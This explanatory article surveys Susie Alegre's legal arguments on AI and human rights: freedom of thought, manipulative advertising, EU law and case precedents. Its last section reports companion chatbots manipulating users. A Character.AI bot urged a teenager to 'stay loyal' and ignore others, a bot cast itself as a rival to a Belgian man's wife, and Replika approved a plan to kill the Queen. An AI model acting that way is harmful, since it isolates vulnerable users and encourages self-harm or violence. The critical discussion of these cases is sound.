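# Susie Alegre's journalism, op-eds and interviews on AI and human rights

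## Alegre's career, books and public commentary

Susie Alegre is an international human rights lawyer and author from the Isle of Man. She writes and speaks about how digital technology, and increasingly artificial intelligence, affects rights that governments have already promised to protect. She makes most of her argument in two books. *Freedom to Think* (2022) is about the right to keep one's mind free from intrusion and manipulation, and *Human Rights, Robot Wrongs* (2024) is about AI in war, sex, the courts and creative work. Alegre generally argues that existing law covers much of what people treat as new about AI. In The Breaker's interview *‘Freedom of thought is freedom from manipulation’*, she said "the real gap" is access to justice, meaning whether someone whose rights a company or government has infringed can afford to go to court and has a court to go to.

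### From extradition law to technology

Alegre, born in 1971, studied French and philosophy at Edinburgh and did not set out to be a lawyer. In the New Statesman's *Susie Alegre Q&A* (2024), she recalled asking a recruitment consultant for a permanent job in finance after university. The consultant told her she would be bored within six months and should travel the world or join the circus. She then spent two years in Spain, where she worked on conflict resolution in the Basque Country. She told Park (2024), in an interview for a secularist magazine, that she first saw human rights law in practice there.

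She qualified as a barrister in 1997 and began with criminal and extradition cases. Parliament had not yet passed the Human Rights Act, and a barrister in the Crown Court "could not cite human rights to your average judge", she told Park. After a couple of years she moved into policy. She worked on extradition law for the campaign group Justice, then for Amnesty International, and later on corruption in Uganda for the European Union and on counter-terrorism in Warsaw for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. According to Garden Court Chambers' *Dr Susie Alegre*, she also spent several years deciding complaints at the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, and from 2014 to 2022 was the Isle of Man's Interception of Communications Commissioner, an oversight post. Her commentary on AI is strongest when it deals with how institutions write, apply and get round rules. She has long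 experience of that from these jobs, but they gave her no training in computer science.

Alegre's biographies disagree about where she works now, mostly because old ones stay online. Women's Media Center lists her as a joint team leader at Doughty Street Chambers, a London set of barristers, and an old Atlantic Books author page adds a senior research fellowship at the University of Roehampton. Both are out of date. By 2 May 2024 she had joined another set, Garden Court Chambers, whose *Dr Susie Alegre’s new book ‘Human Rights, Robot Wrongs’* (2024) introduced her as an associate tenant. Garden Court's undated profile lists Doughty Street as a former position and mentions Roehampton only as the university that awarded her doctorate in 2021. It also lists her as a member of the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files, which oversees the police organisation's wanted-person notices. Atlantic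 Books' *Susie Alegre*, a later author page that is also undated, lists the Interpol post and a senior fellowship at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Canada.

### Cambridge Analytica and *Freedom to Think*

Alegre turned to technology in January 2017, when she read about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data to build psychological profiles of voters and target them with messages. By her own account, she had worked on data protection for years without feeling its importance. She later wrote that this case put her freedom of thought at stake, rather than her privacy. In *Inside Your Head*, Alegre (2021) describes being chilled by the idea that a stranger could use her data to work out how she was thinking or feeling, and then "press my psychological buttons for political purposes".

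She explained the mechanism to Hilary Sutcliffe, host of *Freedom of Thought, with Susie Alegre*, a podcast that the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, released on 21 March 2023. She said the firm was selling insight into people's characters and weak points, and a way to use it on them. Affecting whether a particular kind of person bothered to vote might be enough to change a close result, so the aim need not have been to turn a Remain voter into a Leave voter.

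This is weak evidence about the 2016 votes, because it describes what the company offered its clients and doesn't show that anyone's vote changed. Alegre had been on Facebook and had not campaigned in the Brexit referendum, and she says manipulation may or may not have had something to do with that. Her legal argument doesn't require proof that microtargeting works. Alegre (2022), in *Toward an International Agenda to Protect the Forum Internum*, holds that an attempt to get inside someone's mind can violate the right even when it fails. (*Forum internum* is the legal term for the inner space of the mind.) But this makes it more pressing to say which attempts at persuasion are unlawful, since all advertisers and barristers try to persuade people. When Park asked where the line falls, Alegre answered that it depends on the facts each time and that looking for one magic line would be a trap.

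When Alegre searched for cases and scholarship on freedom of thought in the digital age, she found almost nothing, so she wrote an article herself. *Rethinking Freedom of Thought for the 21st Century* was published later in 2017 as an "Opinion" in the *European Human Rights Law Review*. It suggests that lawyers had neglected the right because they assumed nobody could reach inside a person's head. Her evidence that this assumption was no longer safe included a 2015 Cambridge University study in which researchers, using only people's Facebook likes, gained more insight into their personalities than friends and family had. She also noted that the Council of Europe's guide to human rights for internet users omitted freedom of thought. Some academics were already proposing new rights, such as "cognitive liberty", to fill the gap. Alegre argued instead that the right already existed and that courts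 and governments needed to work out what it meant.

A grant from the Digital Freedom Fund paid for a further year's work in 2019–20, on how litigants might use the idea. This work included a legal opinion supporting a complaint by the campaign group Privacy International to the French data protection authority about mental health websites that shared their visitors' data. *Freedom to Think* followed in April 2022. Alongside the modern material, the book covers older attempts to judge people by their supposed thoughts, such as witch trials. It also includes an Indian murder case in which one court convicted a woman based on brain imaging and another overturned the verdict. The book was shortlisted for the Royal Society of Literature's Christopher Bland Prize in 2023. In the interview with Park, Alegre described freedom of thought as a "burgeoning area of interest" among philosophers, psychologists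 and lawyers.

### ChatGPT and *Human Rights, Robot Wrongs*

Alegre has said in more than one interview that two things prompted her second book. The first was talk, after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, that everyone was now a novelist. She found this "utterly depressing", according to an interview reposted by Practice Source. She told Kimberly Nevala, the host of Pondering AI's *Righting AI with Susie Alegre* (2024), that it bothered her because the enthusiasts did not seem to understand why people make things, not because she feared being replaced. For her, the creativity lies in the work of making rather than in the product. The second was the death of a Belgian man who took his own life after six weeks of intense exchanges with a chatbot.

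Both of these go beyond freedom of thought, because a suicide raises the right to life and an author's claim to a living is an economic and cultural right. So the second book, which Atlantic published on 2 May 2024, covers the whole range of human rights, while the first focused on one. In her New Statesman review, *In defence of the new Luddism*, the barrister Marina Wheeler (2024) found the book's central message to be that AI "needs to serve, rather than subvert, our humanity", and she sounds broadly persuaded. The Freethinker's *The end of the world as we know it* (2024) describes Alegre as "not a total catastrophist" but no utopian either. That seems right, since she told The Breaker that she has no quarrel with AI that spots tumours early or helps to find drugs. She objects to systems that stand in for people or influence them.

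### Articles, papers, podcasts and talks

Alegre's journalism ranges more widely than the books. Of the five op-eds that Women's Media Center lists for 2020 to 2022, the two in City AM, a London business newspaper, are about Ukraine and the British Virgin Islands rather than technology. Later pieces stay closer to technology. *No one will be safe online until we break Big Tech’s toxic algorithms*, one of three op-eds Alegre wrote for the New Statesman, criticizes targeted advertising. The article on National Observer's author page, *Susie Alegre*, blames online systems for spreading climate disinformation. Alegre also has a contributor page, *Susie Alegre*, at Tech Policy Press, an American site on technology and democracy. Wired ran Alegre's essay "Freedom of Thought is a Human Right" in its "World in 2023" issue.

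Alegre has done most of her policy work through CIGI, where she co-led the project behind the special report *Freedom of Thought: Reviving and Protecting a Forgotten Human Right*. Her talks and interviews have mostly been about her second book. She discussed it with a live audience for Futures Podcast's *Human Rights & Robot Wrongs w/ Dr. Susie Alegre* (2024), with the humanist campaigner Andrew Copson for Humanists UK's *In Conversation with Susie Alegre* (2024), and with the Labour peer and former head of Liberty Shami Chakrabarti at the Edinburgh International Book Festival's *Susie Alegre & Shami Chakrabarti*. The latest dated appearance in the table is the International Bar Association's video *AI, ethics and human rights* (2025).

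| Type | Date | Title or subject | Outlet or host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article | 2017 | "Rethinking Freedom of Thought for the 21st Century" | European Human Rights Law Review |
| Op-ed | March 2020 | "The strange human rights question raised by dating apps" | Prospect |
| Op-ed | March 2022 | International law and the war in Ukraine | City AM |
| Op-ed | April 2022 | "The Online Safety Bill endangers us by ignoring digital threats to democracy" | openDemocracy |
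| Op-ed | April 2022 | "Biden May Change the Game in Big Tech Regulation" | Techonomy |
| Op-ed | May 2022 | Corruption and British help in the British Virgin Islands | City AM |
| Op-ed | about 2024 | "Freedom is the key to planning in this disinformation age" | National Observer |
| Policy brief | September 2022 | "Toward an International Agenda to Protect the Forum Internum" | CIGI |
| Special report (project co-leader) | 2024 | "Freedom of Thought" | CIGI |
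| Podcast | 21 March 2023 | Freedom of thought | Carnegie Council |
| Podcast, live | 20 March 2024 | AI, creativity and human rights | Futures Podcast |
| Podcast | 2024 | Both books; companion chatbots | Pondering AI |
| Public talk | 15 May 2024 | "Being Human in the Age of AI" | Humanists UK |
| Festival | 13 August 2024 | "What Makes Us Human" | Edinburgh International Book Festival |
| Video | 13 October 2025 | Risks and regulation of AI | IBA |

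*Dr. Susie Alegre*, a page on the site of the booking agency A-Speakers, lists the Hay, Malaga and Geneva festivals among Alegre's past engagements but gives no dates, so the table omits Hay. The page also advertises a talk called "From Socrates to Sora: Does AI make us stupid?"

Other people's writing about Alegre is separate from her own journalism. The Guardian, for instance, interviewed her on 11 May 2024 and reviewed *Freedom to Think*. Summaries also need some care, since the publisher's abstract for the journal review *Susie Alegre, Human Rights, Robot Wrongs* (2025) contains the phrase "killer robots persuading users to commit crimes", which appears to confuse autonomous weapons with chatbots.

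Alegre's proposed remedies have shifted. In the 2022 policy brief, she wanted the United Nations to appoint a special envoy for the protection of inner freedom, and thought a new expert body might be needed to monitor technologies that interfere with the mind. In 2024, on Pondering AI, she dismissed proposals for an international body and convention on AI as "obfuscation" that put off what national legislators could do at once. The difference may be partly that her earlier proposal started from an existing right, while the ones she rejected started from a technology. The larger reason is probably her view, also expressed in 2024, that international institutions were under greater threat than at any time in 75 years.

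### The legal terms

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR), which the United Nations adopted in 1948, includes rights to life, liberty and privacy, and also to education, health, a share in scientific progress and authors' rights in their work. In most circumstances nobody can take a government to court for breaching it. Alegre values its breadth. She told Nevala on Pondering AI that it turns attention from how to control AI to what about people needs protecting.

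Judges apply the laws that came after the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR). One is the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), a treaty among the member states of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union. A court in Strasbourg enforces the treaty. It is narrower than the UDHR and deals mainly with civil and political rights. The UK's Human Rights Act 1998 makes the main Convention rights part of British law. Public bodies must respect those rights, and courts must interpret other laws consistently with them as far as they can. If a school or an immigration department uses an AI system in a way that breaches someone's rights, that person can ask a judge to review the decision. Alegre calls this "quite a strong protection", but it has limits that matter for AI. British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, only declare that it conflicts with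 the Convention, and the Human Rights Act does not ordinarily bind a private company that sells a chatbot.

Positive obligations are the usual way around that second limit. A state must not violate rights itself, and it must also take reasonable steps to protect people from violations by others, including companies. Alegre argued in 2017 that, for freedom of thought, this should mean laws that stop businesses from interfering with people's minds. A claimant would then sue the government for failing to act. Courts usually let governments choose how to meet such a duty, within limits, so the claimant might win without getting the law they wanted.

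Most rights are qualified. The state may limit freedom of expression or privacy if the measure has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim such as public safety, and is proportionate to that aim. A few rights are absolute, which means the state cannot justify any interference with them. Alegre's usual comparison is torture, which a state cannot excuse on grounds of national security. Article 9 of the Convention contains both kinds of right. *The right to freedom of thought in the European convention on human rights*, a journal article from Middlesex and Oxford universities, describes the right as absolute for a person's inner life and qualified once the person has expressed the thought in some way. A judge in a privacy case can therefore weigh the reasons for collecting the data. In a freedom of thought case, the outcome depends on whether the practice counts as an interference, and a judge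 who knows that the state cannot justify an interference may be more reluctant to find one.

Nobody drafting these texts in the 1940s had machine learning in mind. Alegre's reply is that European judges treat the Convention as a "living instrument". On the Carnegie Council podcast, she gave Sutcliffe an example from her home, the Isle of Man, where police still birched young offenders in the 1970s. Corporal punishment had been common across Europe when governments drew up the Convention, but nearly all of them had since given it up, and the Strasbourg court held that birching had become degrading treatment. The judges in that case could point to a consensus among European states, which does not yet exist for most uses of AI.

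## Legal texts and precedents: freedom of thought and enforceable rights

In *Freedom to Think*, Alegre argues that international law gives absolute protection to what goes on inside a person's head. Under this right, people may keep their thoughts private, nobody may manipulate those thoughts, and nobody may penalise a person for thoughts alone. She also argues that a wrong guess about someone's mind can violate the right as much as a correct one. Because nothing can justify a violation, she concludes that governments should forbid some uses of personal data outright instead of setting conditions for them.

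Treaty law supports the claim of absolute protection fairly well. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, said in 1993 that governments may not suspend freedom of thought even in a public emergency. CIGI's special report, which Alegre wrote with the think tank's managing director, Aaron Shull, goes further and ranks the right with the bans on torture and slavery as *jus cogens*, a norm from which no state may depart. The ECHR gives weaker support, since its list of rights that governments may never suspend includes those two bans but leaves out Article 9, on freedom of thought.

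### Three protections and the wrong guess

The legal scholar Ben Vermeulen set out the three parts in 2006, as the CIGI report acknowledges. Alegre applies them to commercial data and puts much more weight on inference. In *Susie Alegre In conversation with Andrew Kelly*, she explains that people need to keep their thoughts private partly so that nobody can classify or punish them for what they think.

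Witch trials are Alegre's standard example of a wrong guess. A witchfinder sees a wart and a black cat, and the woman burns whether or not she had "a witchy thought", as Alegre put it to Park. Her modern equivalent is the "virtual gaydar". The US researcher Michal Kosinski and his colleagues reported that software could infer people's sexual orientation from a still photograph with fairly high accuracy. Alegre thinks the accuracy doesn't matter, because a government that criminalises homosexuality could punish people based on the software's output whether or not it was correct. Researchers often defend this kind of work as a warning. She told Walter (2022), in *An interview with Susie Alegre*, that this motive does not absolve them, and that no ethics board would approve a project to find out whether torture techniques work.

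The argument is convincing about punishment but weaker about privacy, because a wrong guess reveals nothing the person was keeping secret. Other rights would usually apply as well. A man arrested by police because of what software inferred from his face could rely on his rights to liberty and privacy and on the ban on discrimination, without invoking freedom of thought.

Alegre acknowledged to Walter that many of the practices in the book "wouldn't necessarily amount to a violation" in the strict legal sense. She was pointing out where things are heading and trying to work out where the limits should be. Her firmer statements, such as her description of certain adverts as a violation, are therefore best read as proposals about what courts ought to decide but have not yet decided.

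### Adverts for tents and adverts for gambling

Alegre most wants a ban on surveillance advertising, which infers people's psychology or mood from their data and targets adverts accordingly. She told Kelly that while a web page loads, an automated auction offers the visitor's profile to advertisers, who bid to show that person an advert. The profile, she said, may include signs of mood, such as browsing that suggests anxiety, which can affect the price, the product and the wording of the pitch. Prospect's *Hands off our minds*, a review of the book, puts the number of auctions at 164 per person per day.

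Alegre has no objection to a camping website showing its visitors adverts for tents. In the interview with Walter, she contrasts this with the case of someone scrolling through a miserable Facebook feed at 3 a.m., to whom a company advertises online gambling because the person seems low. The tent advert depends only on the page, whereas the gambling advertiser interprets the person's state of mind and exploits it. Under data protection law, the questions would be what data the company held, whether the user had agreed and whether the company had explained itself. Alegre would skip those questions and make it unlawful to interpret people's feelings in order to manipulate them for advertising, "whatever it is you're advertising".

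Consent would not make the practice lawful. Alegre told Park that nobody who ticks the box understands the consequences, and that even she doesn't know where her data goes. According to Prospect, reading the terms and conditions of the websites an average person visits in a year would take 76 working days. The CIGI report accepts that free and informed consent may sometimes mean there was no interference. But it considers consent irrelevant once a practice clearly violates freedom of thought, just as nobody can lawfully agree to slavery.

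How well any of this works on people is much less certain. Prospect describes technology companies' power to manipulate mental states as "proven", and cites a study that Facebook published in 2014. Facebook had altered the news feeds of about 700,000 users without telling them, and those who saw fewer cheerful posts then wrote slightly gloomier ones. But the researchers counted words and did not measure feelings, and the change was about one word in a thousand. Alegre's view is that even a failed attempt can violate the right. Subliminal advertising is a decent precedent for this, since European countries banned it although, as she told Park, nobody had proved that it worked.

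### What persuasion would remain lawful

The Guardian's reviewer of *Freedom to Think* asked what persuasion would still be lawful if the law banned the manipulation of opinion. Alegre's distinctions allow a partial answer. A billboard, a sermon, a newspaper column or a barrister's closing speech would remain lawful, because each addresses its audience openly and without inferring what any individual thinks or feels. A political party could still publish its manifesto, but it could not identify anxious voters and send each a different threat.

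In the CIGI report, Alegre and Shull try to turn this into a legal test. They begin with four criteria that Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed in 2021: consent, whether a reasonable person would notice the attempt at influence, the imbalance of power between the two sides, and harm. Alegre and Shull treat concealment mainly as evidence of intent and consider manipulation itself a harm. They add other factors, including whether the practice was designed to bypass reason, how long and intense the exposure is, whether it targets weaknesses revealed by the data, and whether people can in practice say no. They want the UN Human Rights Committee to adopt a test of this kind in a General Comment, its formal guidance on what a treaty right means.

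Two examples show how much such a test would have to decide. Alegre told Kelly about the 1920s campaign that sold Lucky Strike cigarettes to women as "torches of freedom". It played on women's hopes of equality to sell them something deadly, but it used no personal data, so it would be lawful under her contrast between tents and gambling. Suppose, too, that a charity detects the same low mood at 3 a.m. and shows the person a suicide helpline number. It has read the person's mind and tried to change it. Alegre can't excuse the charity on the grounds that its purpose is good, since she told Kelly that microtargeting would be as wrong for Obama as for Trump and that "you can never justify it". She could say, probably rightly, that the helpline message informs rather than manipulates, but then she would be judging it by its effect on the person's reasoning and no longer by how the sender used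 the data.

Attaching a long list of factors to an absolute right is also somewhat awkward. If judges must weigh power, exposure, awareness and design to decide whether there was an interference, they are doing, at an earlier stage, much of the balancing that an absolute right is meant to rule out.

### What the EU has banned

European legislators have meanwhile banned some of these practices. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only where the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, whereas Alegre holds that the attempt alone is enough.

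The Act is closer to her view on inferring people's thoughts from their bodies. It prohibits using biometric data, such as images of faces, to sort people by their supposed sexual orientation, political opinions or religious beliefs, which covers the commercial use of a virtual gaydar. As Alegre noted to Park, it also prohibits emotion recognition in schools and workplaces, though with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. Shops may still use cameras to guess which customers are thinking of stealing, a use that worried her in the conversation with Kelly. The Act classes such systems as high-risk, but the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

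The gambling advert might not be covered by any of these rules. The company inferred the person's mood from scrolling and the time of night, so the rules on biometric data do not apply. To use the manipulation ban, a regulator would have to show that significant harm was likely. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, bans online platforms from targeting adverts by profiling people's health, political opinions or sexual orientation. It is unclear whether "seems a bit low tonight" counts as health data, and Alegre's outright ban was meant to avoid such questions.

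### How scholars and reviewers have used the account

Scholars have adopted the three-part account more readily than the conclusions Alegre draws from it. In *The Right to Construct Yourself and Your Identity*, Yildirim-Vranckaert (2024) uses "Alegre's interpretation of Vermeulen's definition" as a working definition and concentrates on manipulation. The article also examines the drafting records of the UDHR, the ECHR and the ICCPR. Charles Malik of Lebanon and René Cassin of France considered inner freedom sacred, and the Soviet delegate wanted atheists and scientists to have the same protection as believers. This history gives judges no guidance on microtargeting. Yildirim-Vranckaert concludes that the right to freedom of thought protects people from manipulation in principle but is too abstract and ambiguous to do so in practice, and that the present framework is not future-proof.

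That is a serious difficulty for Alegre, who often says that the right already exists and only needs to be enforced. She also says the drafters recognised that inferences about a person's thoughts could violate the right. They may well have, but a general worry about inference does not define manipulation.

O'Callaghan, Cronin and colleagues (2023), in *The right to freedom of thought*, find no consensus on what the right protects or how it does so. Their article examines Shaheed's report, which adds a fourth element to the usual three, a duty on states to foster conditions in which people can think freely. They suggest the right may have been neglected for so long because lawyers saw it as more symbolic than practical and assumed that privacy and free expression already covered the same interests.

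Their most troubling objection concerns speech. If one person's right to be free from manipulation is absolute and another's right to speak is qualified, the first takes precedence whenever they conflict. An aggressive reading of freedom of thought could therefore silence people, and could also damage thought itself, since people often work out what they think by talking. Alegre agrees that free thought needs free expression and information, but she told Park that most arguments about expression are "red herrings" because the trouble lies in how algorithms distribute content. Her reply addresses advertising systems better than it addresses a skilled human propagandist who uses no data.

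Reviewers have been warmer. In the Literary Review, David Anderson called the book "engaging and thought-provoking", and the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Book review* said Alegre's expertise in human rights law gave it a place in a crowded market. Mary Fitzgerald suggested in the Financial Times that talk of inner freedom might "capture the popular imagination" where data protection law had failed to, and Alegre told Walter that she hoped for exactly this. Prospect's reviewer agreed with her about the threat but noted that judges can draw on centuries of argument about religion and expression and almost none about thought. The reviewer also wrote that law might not have all the answers, because it governs relations between people and thought is deeply private.

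### "Ethics with teeth"

Technology companies have published many ethical principles for AI, but Alegre told Walter that talk of ethics makes the limits look optional, whereas human rights law is "ethics with teeth". She added that the teeth must not rot "in the mouths of our democracies", meaning that courts and human rights institutions must be able to do their work.

The right to freedom of thought has so far had few serious legal consequences for anyone. Alegre's examples of enforcement come mostly from data protection law, such as the European Data Protection Board's finding that the business model of Meta, Facebook's owner, was unlawful. When she mentioned that finding to Park, she also asked how anyone enforces such laws against powerful companies. Data protection regulators can investigate and impose fines, and people can complain to them without hiring a barrister.

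Enforcing these rights also depends on knowing why a decision was made. An employer's algorithm may reject a job applicant after analysing a CV or social media posts, without the applicant ever learning why. Alegre told The Breaker that this makes it hard to discover whether the cause was discrimination or an unlawful inference about the person's inner life. She would therefore bar AI from some decisions if nobody can explain its output. She sees the same problem in probation and school admissions, where a bad decision can change the course of someone's life.

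Existing law provides part of what Alegre wants. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman who could not get a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she had a right to an intelligible explanation of how the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had used her data. The ruling gives people an explanation after a decision has been made, but Alegre wants to prevent inexplicable systems from being used at all. The weak point of her rule is that software can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it reached the result, and a court can't cross-examine it as it could a person who did the same.

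Alegre sees access to justice as the main gap because the cost of litigation and the risk of losing remain even when the reasons are clear. She relies on one Spanish and one European judgment for other purposes, but both are also good evidence on this point.

### Spain: parties and voters' data

In December 2018 the Spanish parliament added a clause to the electoral law that let political parties collect personal data on people's political opinions as part of their electoral activities. The clause treated this as being in the public interest if there were "adequate safeguards", but did not specify them. Its sponsors had presented it as a way to prevent another Cambridge Analytica. Spain's ombudsman challenged the clause on 5 March 2019, and the Tribunal Constitucional struck it down on 22 May in *Sentencia 76/2019* (2019).

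The judges found that parliament had not identified the specific public interest that justified the collection, had set almost no limits on it, and had not put the safeguards into the law. Two days after the challenge, Spain's data protection agency, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos, had tried to fill the gap with its *Circular 1/2019* (2019), but the court held that only parliament could do so.

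Alegre told Walter that this was the only case she knew of in which a court had used a right equivalent to freedom of thought in this way. The Tribunal Constitucional did discuss that right, which the Spanish constitution calls ideological freedom. The judges said that it includes a right to stay silent about one's politics, and that data protection serves partly to defend it. But they annulled the clause for breaching the right to data protection, and said they had no need to rule on the ombudsman's other grounds, including ideological freedom. They described the right to data protection as "not absolute", and a better-drafted law, with a precise purpose and proper safeguards, might survive. They also left standing a neighbouring paragraph on parties' use of personal data from websites during election periods, because the ombudsman had not challenged it. The CIGI report accurately says only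 that the court recognised ideological freedom as relevant. Alegre's remark to Kelly that the judges saw a fundamental threat to ideological freedom goes further than their ruling.

Two details in the judgment support Alegre's argument better than the part she usually cites. The judges did not require evidence that parties would misuse the data, because the law's vagueness itself endangered people's rights. They also noted that under Spanish law a person's consent alone cannot authorise data processing whose main purpose is to identify that person's ideology, religion or sexual orientation. The law allows such processing on other grounds, so it falls short of the absolute ban Alegre wants, but it is an example of a legislature limiting people's ability to waive this protection.

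The speed of the case supports Alegre's view on access to justice. A public institution with its own power to challenge statutes took this one directly to a court that could annul it, and no voter had to pay a lawyer or prove a personal injury. Alegre contrasts this with Britain. She told Kelly that an exemption in the Data Protection Act still lets parties there profile and target voters.

### Romania: the stray dogs

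The other judgment, the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Georgel and Georgeta Stoicescu v. Romania* (2011), concerns a dog attack rather than data. On 24 October 2000 about seven stray dogs attacked Georgeta Stoicescu, aged 71, outside her home in Bucharest. Some 22,000 people in the city needed medical care after dog attacks that year. Stoicescu broke her thigh bone and injured her head, and by 2003 she could no longer move about. The judges held by six votes to one that Romania had failed in its positive obligation to protect her physical and psychological integrity, which falls under the right to private life.

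Alegre told Kelly that this is "a very good analogy to big tech". The dogs did the damage, but the authorities knew about them and were responsible for protecting people, and no government today can claim ignorance of what large technology companies may do to people's rights. The comparison works up to a point. As the case note *Georgel And Georgeta Stoicescu v Romania* observes, the claim succeeded although the government had no reason to think that this woman was in more danger than anyone else in Bucharest. Someone harmed by a widely used product would be in a similar position. (Alegre also says that the woman "eventually died". She did, but seven years later, and the judgment does not attribute her death to the attack.)

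The duty is modest. The European Court of Human Rights called it an obligation of means, not of result, and said that judges should not choose the best policy on stray dogs. Romania lost because it could not show what it had done to implement its existing rules. A government with an online safety law and a working regulator would have a much stronger defence, even if the law were mediocre. The case also concerned bites and a broken bone, under a qualified right, so it offers little guidance on when influence over the mind becomes unlawful. The dissenting judge, Luis López Guerra, thought the majority had gone too far even on those facts. He wrote that public authorities face nearly unlimited needs with limited means, and that the court had no business deciding that dogs should come before clean water or traffic safety, an argument ministers could also make about chatbots.

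Stoicescu's attempts to sue in Romania are more useful to Alegre than the analogy. The court fee was about €250, and she and her husband lived on about €80 a month. She borrowed €20 and paid that towards the fee. One court threw out her claim because she had not paid in full, and another awarded her about €400. A third took the award away because she had sued the mayor's office instead of the municipal council. She then sued the council and the animal control agency, but lost because the city had by then closed the agency and passed its work to the district mayors. On this part of the case, the Strasbourg judges unanimously held that she had never had a "clear, practical opportunity" to claim compensation. Someone wrongly refused a job or a benefit because of an AI system may face the same difficulty when one company built the model, another adapted it and a public office relied on its output.

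## Individual cases: companion chatbots and the call for a ban

Companion AI, meaning chatbots that people use as friends, romantic partners, therapists or stand-ins for the dead, is the only kind of consumer product that Alegre would take off the market. Her fullest argument against it, *Against the Corporate Capture of Human Connection* (Alegre, 2024), appeared on 10 December 2024, the day after two Texas families sued the chatbot company Character.AI. In it, she calls on legislators to ban the sale of AI "designed to replace human emotional relationships" and to impose heavy penalties on companies that try to evade the ban.

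### Why Alegre prefers a ban to guardrails

Alegre thinks companion chatbots worsen the loneliness that companies sell them to cure, because someone with a partner who is always available and always fascinated has less reason to put up with real people, who are often busy or distracted. As users withdraw, they have fewer friends and relatives around to contradict the chatbot and become easier to manipulate. She compares this to coercive control, a form of domestic abuse in which one partner cuts the other off from family and friends. Her evidence comes from transcripts, including messages that a Character.AI chatbot sent to Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, telling him "Stay loyal to me" and asking him to ignore other women.

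The usual response to such messages is a guardrail, like a filter on sexual content or a helpline number that appears when a user mentions suicide. Alegre argues that a person can drift into isolation without typing anything that would trigger these guardrails. She told The Breaker that guardrails are "a false flag" and that anything purporting to replace human interaction is already manipulation, regardless of the software's output. She wants legislators to act without waiting for proof, as Europe did with subliminal advertising.

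Coercive control is a good description of some of the transcripts, but it would be hard to use in court. The English offence applies only between people who are "personally connected", such as partners or relatives, and a company has no such connection to its users. The prosecutor must also show that the accused knew, or ought to have known, that the behaviour would have a serious effect. This requirement is probably the most useful part of the comparison, because a company has records of how its users behave and could not easily claim ignorance.

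Alegre gave another reason in The Evolving Leader's *Being Human in the Age of AI with Susie Alegre*. She said judgment is part of empathy, and that someone with a terrible plan needs to hear that it is terrible, though people often recommend AI therapy because users can talk without anyone judging them. A company can partly address her concern by training a chatbot to disagree with its users, but the chatbot still won't be someone who knows the user's family and will ring them.

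She also worries that a company might let someone build their ideal partner for free, then downgrade it and charge a premium to restore it. She warned The Breaker of "two tiers of friendship", one for people who can pay. There is some sign of this already. *The Quest for Connection in AI Companions* (Baggot, 2025) reports that some platforms prompt users to pay extra for more revealing pictures of their chatbot, and that changes in company policy can leave users with a companion they no longer recognise. Consumer law could deal with much of this through rules on pricing and notice, without a ban.

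She has also suggested milder measures. On Pondering AI, recorded the week the article came out, she said legislators could make it illegal to sell companion AI to anyone, or only to under-18s, and could use such a law as a brake while they decided what they wanted. Three months earlier, on Policy Prompt's *Siri, Tell Us About Human Rights and Robot Wrongs*, she put more emphasis on criminal liability for the people who design, sell and deploy chatbots. The prospect of prosecution, she said, "really focuses the mind". Her host Paul Samson objected that the law has rarely held weapons makers responsible for what others do with their products. Alegre answered that AI companies often run the products they invent, which puts them closer to the harm.

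That is a fair reply, but it leaves open what the crime would be. English law already punishes encouraging suicide or another offence, but generally only if the person intended or foresaw the result. Chatbot designers almost never intend it. A workable offence would instead need to punish something like releasing a product without reasonable testing, and courts would still have to discuss guardrails to decide what testing was reasonable.

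### The Belgian man and the Windsor intruder

The Belgian man whose death helped prompt Alegre's second book was a married father of two, whom the press called Pierre. He was acutely anxious about climate change and talked about it with a chatbot in early 2023. He came to believe that only AI could save the planet, and the chatbot's messages presented it as a rival to his wife. He then took his own life. His widow told reporters that he would still be alive if not for the chatbot.

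Her view deserves weight, since she knew him and had read the conversations. But it is a bereaved person's judgment about what caused his death, and no court appears to have tested it. He was also ill before the conversations began. Alegre acknowledged on Policy Prompt that the chatbot's contribution was "debatable" in both this case and the Windsor case. In her article, she gives no such caveat and says it is already clear that companion AIs can cause serious harm.

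The Windsor case is easier to check because it went through a criminal court. Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle, armed, on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him on 5 October 2023 to nine years in custody, starting in a psychiatric hospital. Alegre misdates both events, writing that he was sentenced in September 2023 and saying in interviews that the break-in happened on Christmas Eve.

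Those minor slips matter less than the order of events. Earlier in 2021, Chail had applied for military and police jobs to get near the royal family. He joined Replika, the app on which he created his AI girlfriend, only at the start of December, about three weeks before the break-in. The judge found that he had homicidal thoughts, and acted on them, before he became psychotic. So the chatbot did not give him the idea, but it repeatedly approved of it, in messages that prosecutors read out in court.

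Alegre argues that a real girlfriend might have talked Chail out of it, called the police, or faced charges herself for egging him on. That's plausible, but the comparison holds only if Chail would have confided in a person without the app, and he might have confided in nobody.

### The Character.AI lawsuits

Setzer died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024) that October against the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The complaint alleges wrongful death, negligence and deceptive trade practices. It also alleges that developers deliberately give such systems human qualities to blur fiction and reality. Google does not own Character.AI, but Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google had paid nearly $3 billion to rehire the two founders and license the technology, and that Google stressed the two companies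 were separate.

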